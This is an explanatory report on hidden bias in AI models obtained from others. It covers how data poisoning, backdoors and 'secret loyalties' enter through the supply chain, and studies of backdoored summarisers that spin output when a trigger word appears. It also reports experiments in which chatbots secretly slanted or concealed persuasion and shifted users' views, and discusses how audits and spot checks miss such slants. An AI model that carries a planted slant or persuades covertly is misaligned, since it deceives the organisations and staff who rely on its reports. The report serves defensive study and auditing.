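# Hidden bias in AI models obtained from others: how it enters, what it does to an organisation's work, and how to check for it

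## What a covertly biased model is and how it reaches an organisation

A covertly biased AI language model has a planted or inherited tendency to favour or disfavour a person, product, state or view, and its users haven't been told about it. The bias is part of the model, so anyone who copies the model copies the bias. The problem concerns any organisation that downloads or buys a model from someone else and uses it to summarise documents, analyse them or write reports. Staff can read what the model writes, but it is much harder to find out how it came to write that way, and the firm that sold it may not know either.

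### How a language model is made

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each of its simple processing units acts on the others. A large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, describes how developers arrive at these numbers. They first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. In *pretraining*, they run this text through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Developers can then change how the model behaves through *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Much the same procedure can make a model polite,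 better at radiology, or inclined to praise one manufacturer's products.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations start from an existing model. Some developers keep their model's weights private and let customers query it over the internet. Others publish the weights, making it an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and alter. One advantage of open-weight models, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, is that users need not share their data with third parties, which matters to an office with confidential files.

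A *base model* is the model someone starts from, and a *derived model* is whatever they make from it by further training, merging or compression. Merging blends the weights of several models into one, and compression stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models people share online, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its design or code. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, because the student does not reuse the teacher's weights.

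A model's weights are harder to check than ordinary software. An auditor can read code and find the bad line, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its files. Nor can anyone repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights. A checksum (a short code computed from a file) can therefore confirm that a file has not changed since its publication, but not that its publisher made it as described.

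An outsider can change a model's behaviour by *data poisoning*, which means placing material in its training data for that purpose. This can create a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called the *trigger*. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a subject or a kind of task.

### From the laboratory to the office

When a laboratory publishes the weights of a new model, its staff know which sources and fine-tuning examples they used and what they were trying to achieve, although none of them has read more than a tiny fraction of the web text in the training data. Anyone who downloads the model receives the weights, some code to run them and a model card, which is a page where the publisher describes the model. The publisher usually doesn't release the training data. The downloader can therefore run the model, question it and examine its weights, but has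 to trust the publisher's account of how it was made.

A third party now fine-tunes the model, perhaps to improve its legal drafting, and uploads the altered copy to Hugging Face, the main public hub for such files. The third party knows what went into the fine-tuning but has to trust the laboratory about everything before it. Anyone who later uses the copy has to trust them both. The record of who made a model, from what, and who has changed it since is its *provenance*, and Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to report it honestly. The field that names a model's parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir count 2.9 million model repositories there in July 2026, and cite an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of the models named no parent.

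Altered copies of models are common, and many come from strangers. One popular kind is the "abliterated" model, whose weights someone has edited so that it no longer refuses requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names by November, most of them from individual uploaders. Because abliteration itself changes the weights, a user who finds that a copy differs from the original can't tell from that alone whether someone also added a backdoor.

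Next a vendor takes the uploaded copy and builds a product on it. The vendor can still test the model and examine its weights if it chooses to, but its customers see only a brand name. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company until it confirmed them. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. Neither article alleges a planted bias, but the case is relevant because paying customers learned the model's origin from people outside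 the company. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* notes that other product companies build on Chinese open-weight models for the same reasons as Cursor.

Even a customer who asks the right question may struggle to check the answer. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model. The company needs to know whether the contractor started from the agreed base model, and whether each later update still descends from it. This matters because derived models inherit weaknesses from their parents, and inputs that attackers have tuned to mislead a base model work better on its descendants than inputs tuned on an unrelated model.

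The office that buys the product comes last. Its staff enter documents and get reports back. They may not know which model is being used, they usually cannot obtain the weights, and if the vendor hosts the model, they cannot prevent it from being changed. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that on one widely cited test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public change log and no way for customers to return to the earlier version. That change had nothing to do with bias, but a vendor could replace a sound model with a slanted one just as quietly, and without meaning to.

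### Four sources of bias

The *maker* has the most freedom to bias a model, because it chooses the training data and the fine-tuning examples. A maker may slant a model to obey its government's law or to please its owner, and may or may not admit it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the extreme form a secret loyalty, which a model has when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to those it affects. That actor could be a state, a corporation, or an executive of the AI company itself. The whole company need not be involved, since an insider with access to the training could do this without colleagues knowing.

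A *later modifier* needs only a published model and some examples. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned such a model in about an hour for under $100. This was a demonstration, but the price suggests that cost will deter few people.

A *polluter of the training data* corrupts the text a model learns from without touching the model itself. Developers pretrain on public web text, including personal sites and blog posts, so, as Anthropic observes, anyone can write something that may end up in a future model's training data. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise describes poisoning as spreading online content designed to corrupt training data. The model's maker is then also a victim, and can honestly assure customers that it planted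 nothing. Polluters can also poison the smaller datasets that developers share for fine-tuning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding assistants to run an attacker's commands.

Bias can also enter a model by *accident*. Text from the web over-represents some countries, languages and opinions, and a model trained on it learns the imbalance. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* recalled older examples, such as face recognition that identified women and darker-skinned people poorly because developers had built it mainly on photographs of white men. The article raised the concern that somebody could produce similar biases on purpose, through the data.

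A model biased by accident can look the same from outside as one biased on purpose, because the same training examples change the weights in the same way whether the person who chose them was malicious or careless. Even something that resembles a backdoor can be an accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) allows that either malicious activity or a benign failure could produce a model that behaves normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. An experiment relayed in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) makes this more plausible. Researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator. The researchers did this deliberately, but the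 fine-tuning data contained no malevolent goals for a filter to catch, and a well-meaning developer might create something similar without noticing.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and had emerged from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the episode to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism can look like, "whether deliberate or not". An outsider would need the training records or a candid insider to establish whether it was deliberate, because the model's answers alone can't show this. A slant does the same damage to an office's reports either way, but intent matters more when the office decides whether to accept the supplier's next version.

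### Always on, triggered, or written into the prompt

If a model always overrates one supplier's bids, someone who runs enough comparisons with the names swapped has a fair chance of noticing. A backdoored model might show this bias only when the documents mention a certain ministry, or only when the task is a risk assessment, and a tester who never tries those conditions will see a normal model. Other cases fall in between. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies loyalties by how widely they activate and by how much latitude the model has in acting on them. Activation ranges from a single password to every conversation, and latitude ranges from one fixed output to whatever would serve the favoured party.

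Research on backdoors often uses two rates. The *attack success rate* is the share of answers that show the planted behaviour when its condition is met, so a backdoor with a rate of 90% fails in one triggered answer out of ten. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean models that a test wrongly flags as poisoned. It deserves more attention than it gets, because poisoned models are presumably rare. For example, if an organisation screens 1,000 models, one of them poisoned, with a test whose false positive rate is 1%, it will get about ten false alarms and at most one correct detection.

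A slant can also come from outside the weights. The *system prompt* is text that a product's operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An instruction there to avoid criticising a certain company would bias every report. The operator can add or remove such an instruction at any time without retraining the model, so an organisation's earlier test of the product may no longer apply. Model files can also carry such instructions in the *chat template*, a small script that formats each conversation before the model processes it. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, examined templates from about 156,000 model files as of January 2026, narrowed them to about 50 distinct ones worth reading, and found nothing malicious.

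ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security publisher malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The uploader of two of them hid a program in the model files, then updated the templates a few days later with instructions meant to get users to run it. Anyone who checked the templates on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong.

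### What is known about real cases

There is plenty of laboratory evidence that hidden behaviour can be planted in a model. In 2019 the American intelligence research agency IARPA announced a programme called TrojAI, in which researchers built large sets of clean and deliberately backdoored models to test whether anyone could tell them apart (Resilience Media, 2026). By 2025 researchers had published enough attacks on language models for *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) to propose a common vocabulary and six measures for comparing them. More recently, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors with a realistic degree of access, who could only question the models, failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves in all of this work, so it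 shows that doing so is possible, and in some settings hard to detect, but not how often it happens outside research.

Researchers have also measured slants in models that people use every day, most clearly on subjects that the maker's government censors. These measurements do not by themselves show who caused the slants or whether anyone meant to deceive.

Criminals already use model hubs to spread malware. Cesarano and Monperrus mention roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that researchers exposed in February 2024 because loading them ran an attacker's code. In May 2026 HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that impersonated an OpenAI release, with a model card copied almost word for word. It installed a program that steals data from Windows computers, and its download counter had passed 200,000 before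 Hugging Face removed it. The models that malspark found also carried or fetched malware. As far as anyone has reported, none of these attackers wanted to change a model's output about a person or a country. But a biased model could spread the same way, and a malware scanner would not detect the bias.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly proven case of someone deliberately biasing a model and an organisation being deceived by its reports, though some material reads as if there were. Nexus SecOps' *SC-115* is an invented training exercise about a poisoned model that rated the tone of news and social media posts. In the exercise, the model was downloaded 14,217 times and affected 38 business systems, and its makers used it to distort how two listed companies appeared around their earnings announcements. On its page *Data poisoning*, the security vendor Vectra AI calls the threat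 "no longer theoretical", citing the malware of May 2026 and a laboratory study. It also acknowledges that no analyst or survey source it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

People can reasonably disagree about how reassuring the lack of recorded cases is. There may be few attempts, because stolen passwords bring in money quickly, while a slanted report benefits only someone with an interest in a particular decision. But attempts may also go unnoticed. Malware leaves a file that an investigator can take apart, whereas the victim of a biased summary has a plausible document and no reason to call an investigator.

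## How a biased model skews reports, and why confident answers hide it

A report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose an office asks a model to summarise its file on a supplier. According to the file, the supplier delivered 46 of its last 50 orders on time, had a security breach in March that it closed within two days, and charges 8% more than its nearest rival. One summary might describe a reliable firm that contained a security incident within two days. Another might describe a firm that charges more than its rival, missed four deadlines and had a security breach in March. Both are accurate, but a manager who saw only the first would probably renew the contract, while one who saw only the second would probably ask for other bids.

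### Slanting a report without a false sentence

A model can tilt this report in at least six ways, and one report may combine several of them.

| What varies | In the supplier's favour | Against the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts appear | Gives the delivery record, omits the price | Gives the breach and the price, omits the quick repair |
| Their order | Opens with the deliveries and leaves the breach to the last page | Opens with the breach |
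| Their framing | "Contained an incident" | "Suffered a breach" |
| Hedging | "Is reliable"; "may have had a minor lapse" | "Appears reliable so far"; "had a serious lapse" |
| Ranking of options | Lists renewal first and calls it the safe choice | Lists renewal last, as a fallback |
| Sources cited | The supplier's own audit and a satisfied customer | A rival's complaint and a critical press article |

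Someone who has only the finished report can check some of these. Uneven hedging is visible in the text, for instance where one party "found" something and the other only "claims" it. Omission isn't visible, because the reader would have to open the file to learn that a fact is missing, and people commission summaries to avoid doing that. Citations can be only partly checked, because a reader can confirm that every source is genuine and still not know which sources the model passed over.

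Models with no planted bias also change the slant of what they summarise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of news interviews and Amazon reviews with the originals. Most of the models tested, which included Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, for example from neutral to negative. A smaller model, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. In the interviews, the changes ran in both directions, with 7.3% to 8.6% of summaries turning a neutral text negative and at least 8.9% turning a negative text neutral. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. But if a clean model reframes even one text in seven, a single slanted summary is poor evidence of a planted bias. A planted bias would repeatedly shift summaries of a particular subject in the same direction.

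Developers' usual tests wouldn't reveal biased framing. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), which introduced a test for framing in AI news summaries, observes that evaluations of machine-written text mostly leave out framing. Two summaries can both fit the facts while one emphasises a judgement of the event. A vendor may therefore truthfully quote a high accuracy score for a model's summaries without knowing how they frame events.

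### A summariser that turned favourable on cue

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) showed that someone could bias a news summariser on purpose. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in the model that was triggered by a single chosen word, such as the name of a person or company. When that word appeared, the model favoured wording that a separate sentiment-rating program would class as positive. They called this *model spinning*, after the spin of politics and public relations.

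To measure the effect, the researchers replaced a name in test articles with the chosen word, then ran both the original summariser and the altered one. The original produced positive summaries for 41.2% of these articles and the altered one for 65.3%. On articles without the word, the altered model's figure was 40.3%, so testing it on ordinary news would not have revealed the bias. Its accuracy score, ROUGE-1, also hardly changed. ROUGE-1 reflects how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote for the same article. The original model scored 41.7, while the altered model scored 40.2 with the word present and 41.9 without it.

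One article was about the Scottish town of Livingston. The original model's summary described it as a small town with some of the country's last mining communities. The summary from a version spun to be positive described optimism about the town's future, and the summary from a version spun to be negative described local people disappointed by a lack of progress. Both spun summaries scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the original. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that spun summaries were not always grammatical or correct, and that ROUGE doesn't measure truthfulness.

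Spinning is possible because an article has many acceptable summaries. A backdoored program that only labels reviews as positive or negative has to give a wrong label whenever the trigger appears, and a tester with the right labels can catch it. A backdoored summariser can produce a favourable summary that is still acceptable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that this is true of any task with many valid outputs, and they also spun models that translate or continue text. Most tasks an office wants a language model to do have many valid outputs.

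The method worked better on some datasets than on others. On summaries of chat conversations, the share of positive results rose by 23.5 percentage points. On a collection from 38 news publishers, it rose by only 2.5, and the accuracy score fell by more than in the main test. The summariser had 140 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards.

These figures also show that a reviewer can learn little from one summary. The original model was positive about 41% of the time and the spun model about 65%, so the spun model is only about 1.6 times as likely to produce a positive summary. A reviewer who began with a faint suspicion should be only slightly more suspicious after reading one. Finding the spin takes many summaries and a comparison, as in the statistical tests for slant.

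### People who write with a slanted assistant

Several experiments have tested whether slanted text changes what people write and think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made it suggest arguments for social media to some writers and against it to others. Writers with the assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side in any given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided.

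Laziness explains only part of this. Participants accepted only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote 63% entirely themselves. Jakesch and colleagues scored the posts from −1 (social media is bad) to +1 (social media is good). The assistant shifted the score by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and still shifted it by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

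Few of the participants noticed the bias. When the assistant agreed with their own view, only 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced. When it disagreed, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. This is worrying for an office because staff are least likely to report a bias that matches their own opinion.

A larger study from an overlapping team appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with an assistant that favoured it. The opinions of those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale,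 than the opinions of those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty or fracking. The views of those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the views of those without one did not change. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

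Interviews may explain why people don't notice the influence. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) combined interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of the work and had partly displaced thinking up ideas. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but the assistant had already influenced its subject matter. An analyst who uses AI only for the first draft is in much the same position.

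### People who read and then decide

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to office work. In the study, 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, acted as a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each participant drew up a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The researchers had assigned each person a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, without telling them.

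Participants shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's slant, even when it ran against their own politics. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants sent only about five messages on average.

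In a second task, participants used the chatbots to learn about obscure political subjects, such as a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot shifted the views of participants from both parties. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had also shifted views in a liberal direction. An organisation may therefore have trouble finding an unbiased model to compare others with.

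Fisher and colleagues also found no significant difference in the chatbots' use of persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority, but the framing differed. The conservative chatbot emphasised the safety of citizens and what veterans had sacrificed, and the liberal one investing in a fairer society. A reviewer may therefore find no more pushy language in a slanted report than in a neutral one.

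In these experiments the researchers instructed a model to be slanted. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that also included summaries written without such an instruction. In it, 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia's words or in factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries. It was 3.67 when the researchers had asked GPT-4o for a liberal framing and 3.36 when they had asked for a conservative one.

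A tenth of a point is a small effect. Wikipedia also has a framing of its own, so the result doesn't establish which of the two texts was neutral. But the default slant had about half the effect of the deliberate liberal one, even though nobody had told the model to persuade anyone.

The largest effects come from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five leading models, which either only displayed the sponsored books first or tried to persuade the participant to choose one.

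| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged over participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Changing only the order of the books had little effect, and the 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. What the chatbot wrote about the books mattered far more. Of the six kinds of slant, ranking may therefore have less effect than it seems to when people can browse the alternatives. A manager who receives a report with a single recommendation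 can't browse them, so this result may not apply.

The chatbot that concealed its persuasion sold a third fewer sponsored books than the one that persuaded openly, but still nearly twice as many as the search page. Anyone planting a bias in a model probably faces the same trade-off between concealment and influence, because a slant strong enough to settle a decision is also easier to notice.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) found that covert influence doesn't require much psychological skill. In the study, 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. The assistant with only a hidden aim could be as effective as the one that also had the tactics.

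It is unclear how far these findings apply to professional analysts. The participants in the large experiments were mostly members of the public, without an analyst's files or a supervisor. The researchers usually measured opinions straight afterwards, so the effect might fade in a week, or build up in someone who uses the same assistant every day. The instructed slants were also strong, a deliberate choice by Jakesch and colleagues to see what was possible.

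### Why a confident answer is hard to doubt

The difference between "this is certain" and "I think" is usually informative when a colleague writes them, but often isn't when a language model does. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which researchers can estimate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The questions were multiple-choice or short-answer, so every answer was plainly right or wrong. When people saw the model's standard explanations, they overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

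Readers may take a report's length, headings and reasons as signs of care, because a person would have needed effort to produce them. A model can produce them just as easily for a poor judgement as for a sound one.

People also defer to a machine when its answer differs from theirs. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system that, unknown to them, was biased. They changed their answer in 32.7% of trials when the system's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% when it matched. Deferring is sensible if the system is better at the task, but this one was biased, and working with it made people's own judgements more biased too. Judging faces is very different from reviewing procurement reports, and the AI system was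 not a chatbot. Still, a reviewer who reads a model's conclusion before forming their own is in a similar position, except that they have no first answer to defend.

The damage may not show up in the usual performance figures. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people make decisions with two kinds of AI support, one that gave a recommendation and one built around hypotheses for the user to weigh. People performed equally well overall with both, but those who received recommendations settled for less evidence, which changed the pattern of their mistakes. Two inspectors can have the same error rate even if one mostly passes bad parts and the other mostly rejects good ones, but a dishonest supplier would benefit much more from the first. An office that only counts how many AI-assisted decisions turned out well could similarly miss a change in the kind of mistakes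 its staff make.

Most of these experiments had a benchmark, even if it was only an unaided group, but a real report often has none. If a model rates a political risk as "moderate", nobody can look up the correct rating, and two competent analysts might disagree about it even without AI. A reviewer who would have written "high" can't prove the model wrong. They have only their own opinion to set against several pages of orderly argument, and many busy reviewers would let "moderate" stand.

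### What seems to help, and how much

Warning people about a model's bias may not stop it from influencing them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Dolan reports that this surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. In the bookshop experiment, labels and a warning together roughly doubled the detection score. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop too small to rule out chance. Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and that these people shifted about as much as the rest. They add that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

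Warnings may still help an organisation in a way these experiments didn't test. Participants who noticed the bias could only try to resist it, but an employee can report it so that someone else can test the model. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that only 22.3% of people noticed the persuasion when the chatbot promoted books without hiding it. When those people named the books they thought it had favoured, they were right about 80% of the time. An office should therefore take a complaint about slant seriously, but treat the absence of complaints as weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

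The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about AI protects people from a model's bias. In one analysis by Fisher and colleagues, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the slant. The effect was marginal or absent elsewhere in the study, and Fisher and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from an American law school entrance test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their results but judged them less accurately. General training in how AI works may be useful for other reasons, but it would be unwise to rely on it to protect people from a model's bias.

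Expertise in the subject is a more plausible safeguard. Requarth, who writes about scientists' use of AI, grants that a specialist can spot a wrong date or a misread law that a novice would miss. But he argues that rejecting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's idea of the problem has changed. For example, an engineer may correct every figure in a risk report without asking why it covers three risks but not a fourth.

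He supports this with research on other professions. Manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students' valuations. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property itself. When 50 specialists read mammograms with a computer aid, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers. Benk and Miller also found that experts were as susceptible as novices to the shift in how much evidence they required. But as Requarth says, nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field over time to see whether their thinking changes. Experts with months to work on a familiar subject may do better than experts in a short experiment.

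When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording of a model's explanations to match its actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps with ordinary errors, but it would probably do much less against a planted bias. The model's confidence reflects how strongly its weights favour an answer, and training it to prefer one supplier makes the weights favour that supplier. The model could then express high confidence in its slanted recommendation, and the wording would still match its actual confidence.

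The remaining options concern the order of work. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. This personal habit hasn't been tested as a remedy, but it fits the evidence. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writers who probably already held the opposite view accepted fewer suggestions and were three times as likely to notice the imbalance. An office could ask a reviewer to read the source documents and note the main points before opening the model's summary. This takes up time the summary was supposed to save, so few offices will do it for every report.

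### Errors that passed review

An Australian case shows that professional review can miss fabricated sources. In December 2024 the government's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine its system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

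In a letter of September 2025, which Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI tools for two small jobs just before publication, shortening an existing summary of a court case and completing the footnotes in a standard format. A language model asked to complete a reference will readily produce a plausible one, whether or not the work exists. There are no reports that anyone tampered with the models, and the mistakes favoured nobody in particular.

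According to the letter, the whole team had been trained in responsible use of AI, including the importance of checking output against its sources, and staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a later letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if the review took place but was inadequate, which is perhaps the most common way for reviews to fail.

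An outsider found the problem. Correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations includes a press enquiry that passed on the concerns of an academic who studies welfare. One suspect reference attributed a book on administrative justice and Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, to a real legal scholar. Someone who knew the field could see that the reference was wrong, and a library catalogue could confirm it. Deloitte then searched the whole report and found more errors. It refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

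Deloitte maintained in the corrected version that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). If so, the errors that led the firm to give a refund were among the least consequential in the document, and they came to light because they were easy to check. Anyone can look up whether a cited book exists. If the model had instead left the two strongest criticisms out of the case summary, every footnote would still have been correct, and the academic would have had much less evidence to send to a journalist.

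### How much a spot check catches

Most offices can't check every report, so they check a sample. Suppose an office produces 1,000 reports a year with a biased model, and the bias affects only the 20 reports on one subject. Reviewers read 5% of all reports, chosen at random. When they read a slanted one, they spot the slant one time in five.

Each slanted report has a 95% chance of not being reviewed. The chance that none of the 20 is reviewed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so in more than one year out of three, no reviewer opens a slanted report. The chance of a reviewer catching a particular slanted report is 1%, because the office must select it (5%) and the reviewer must then spot the slant (20%). The chance that reviewers catch none of the 20 is therefore 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

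The one-in-five detection rate is an assumption, but it is in line with the experiments. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 10% to 30% of people noticed the slant, depending on whether they shared the assistant's view. In the bookshop experiment, 22.3% noticed when the chatbot persuaded openly and 14.6% when it hid its intent. Fisher and colleagues found the highest rate, 54%, but they asked participants directly whether the model was biased, which reviewers in an office may never ask themselves. Even at 54%, the chance of catching nothing all year is about 58%. Better reviewers can't reduce that chance below 36%, because they don't see every report.

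Reviewing more reports at random helps a little, but choosing them carefully helps much more. If the office doubles its random reviews to 100 reports a year, the chance of catching nothing falls from 82% to about 67%. Suppose instead that it can name five subjects on which somebody might want to influence it, such as a large contract or a foreign government, and that each accounts for 20 reports. If it uses its original 50 reviews on those 100 reports, and the biased subject is among the five, each slanted report has a 50% chance of review and a 10% chance of being caught. The chance of catching nothing then falls to about 12%. If the biased subject is not among the five, the office catches nothing, so it should keep some random checks as well.

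These sums assume that a reviewer has an independent one-in-five chance of noticing the slant in each report. If that were true, and the office had all 20 slanted reports reviewed, the chance of missing the slant in every one would be about 1%. But someone who shares the model's slant, or who knows the subject only from its earlier reports, will probably miss it every time. If one reviewer in five can see the slant and the other four never will, giving all 20 reports to the same person leaves an 80% chance of finding nothing. The office would do better to divide them among several people who disagree about the subject.

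## How planted web text and state media shape what models say

Anyone who publishes text on the open web can influence what a language model writes, without access to the model. Programs called crawlers copy the text, and developers train models on the copies. When someone in an office later asks about a country or a supplier, the model may repeat claims from those pages, usually without naming the source.

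One of the main sources of training text is Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. By February 2024 it covered more than 250 billion pages spanning 17 years, according to Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They point out that state-owned outlets often make their articles free to read. Independent newspapers are making their work harder to collect, and some, such as the *New York Times*, are suing to stop AI companies from using it. The text that is easiest to gather can therefore favour governments even if no government planned it.

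### Learned in training or found by search

Web text can affect a model's answers in two ways. If the model trained on the text, the effect is in the weights and in every copy of them. The text can also reach the model through *retrieval*, in which the product searches the web when the user asks a question and gives the model the pages it finds. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so a bad page affects an answer only if the search finds it.

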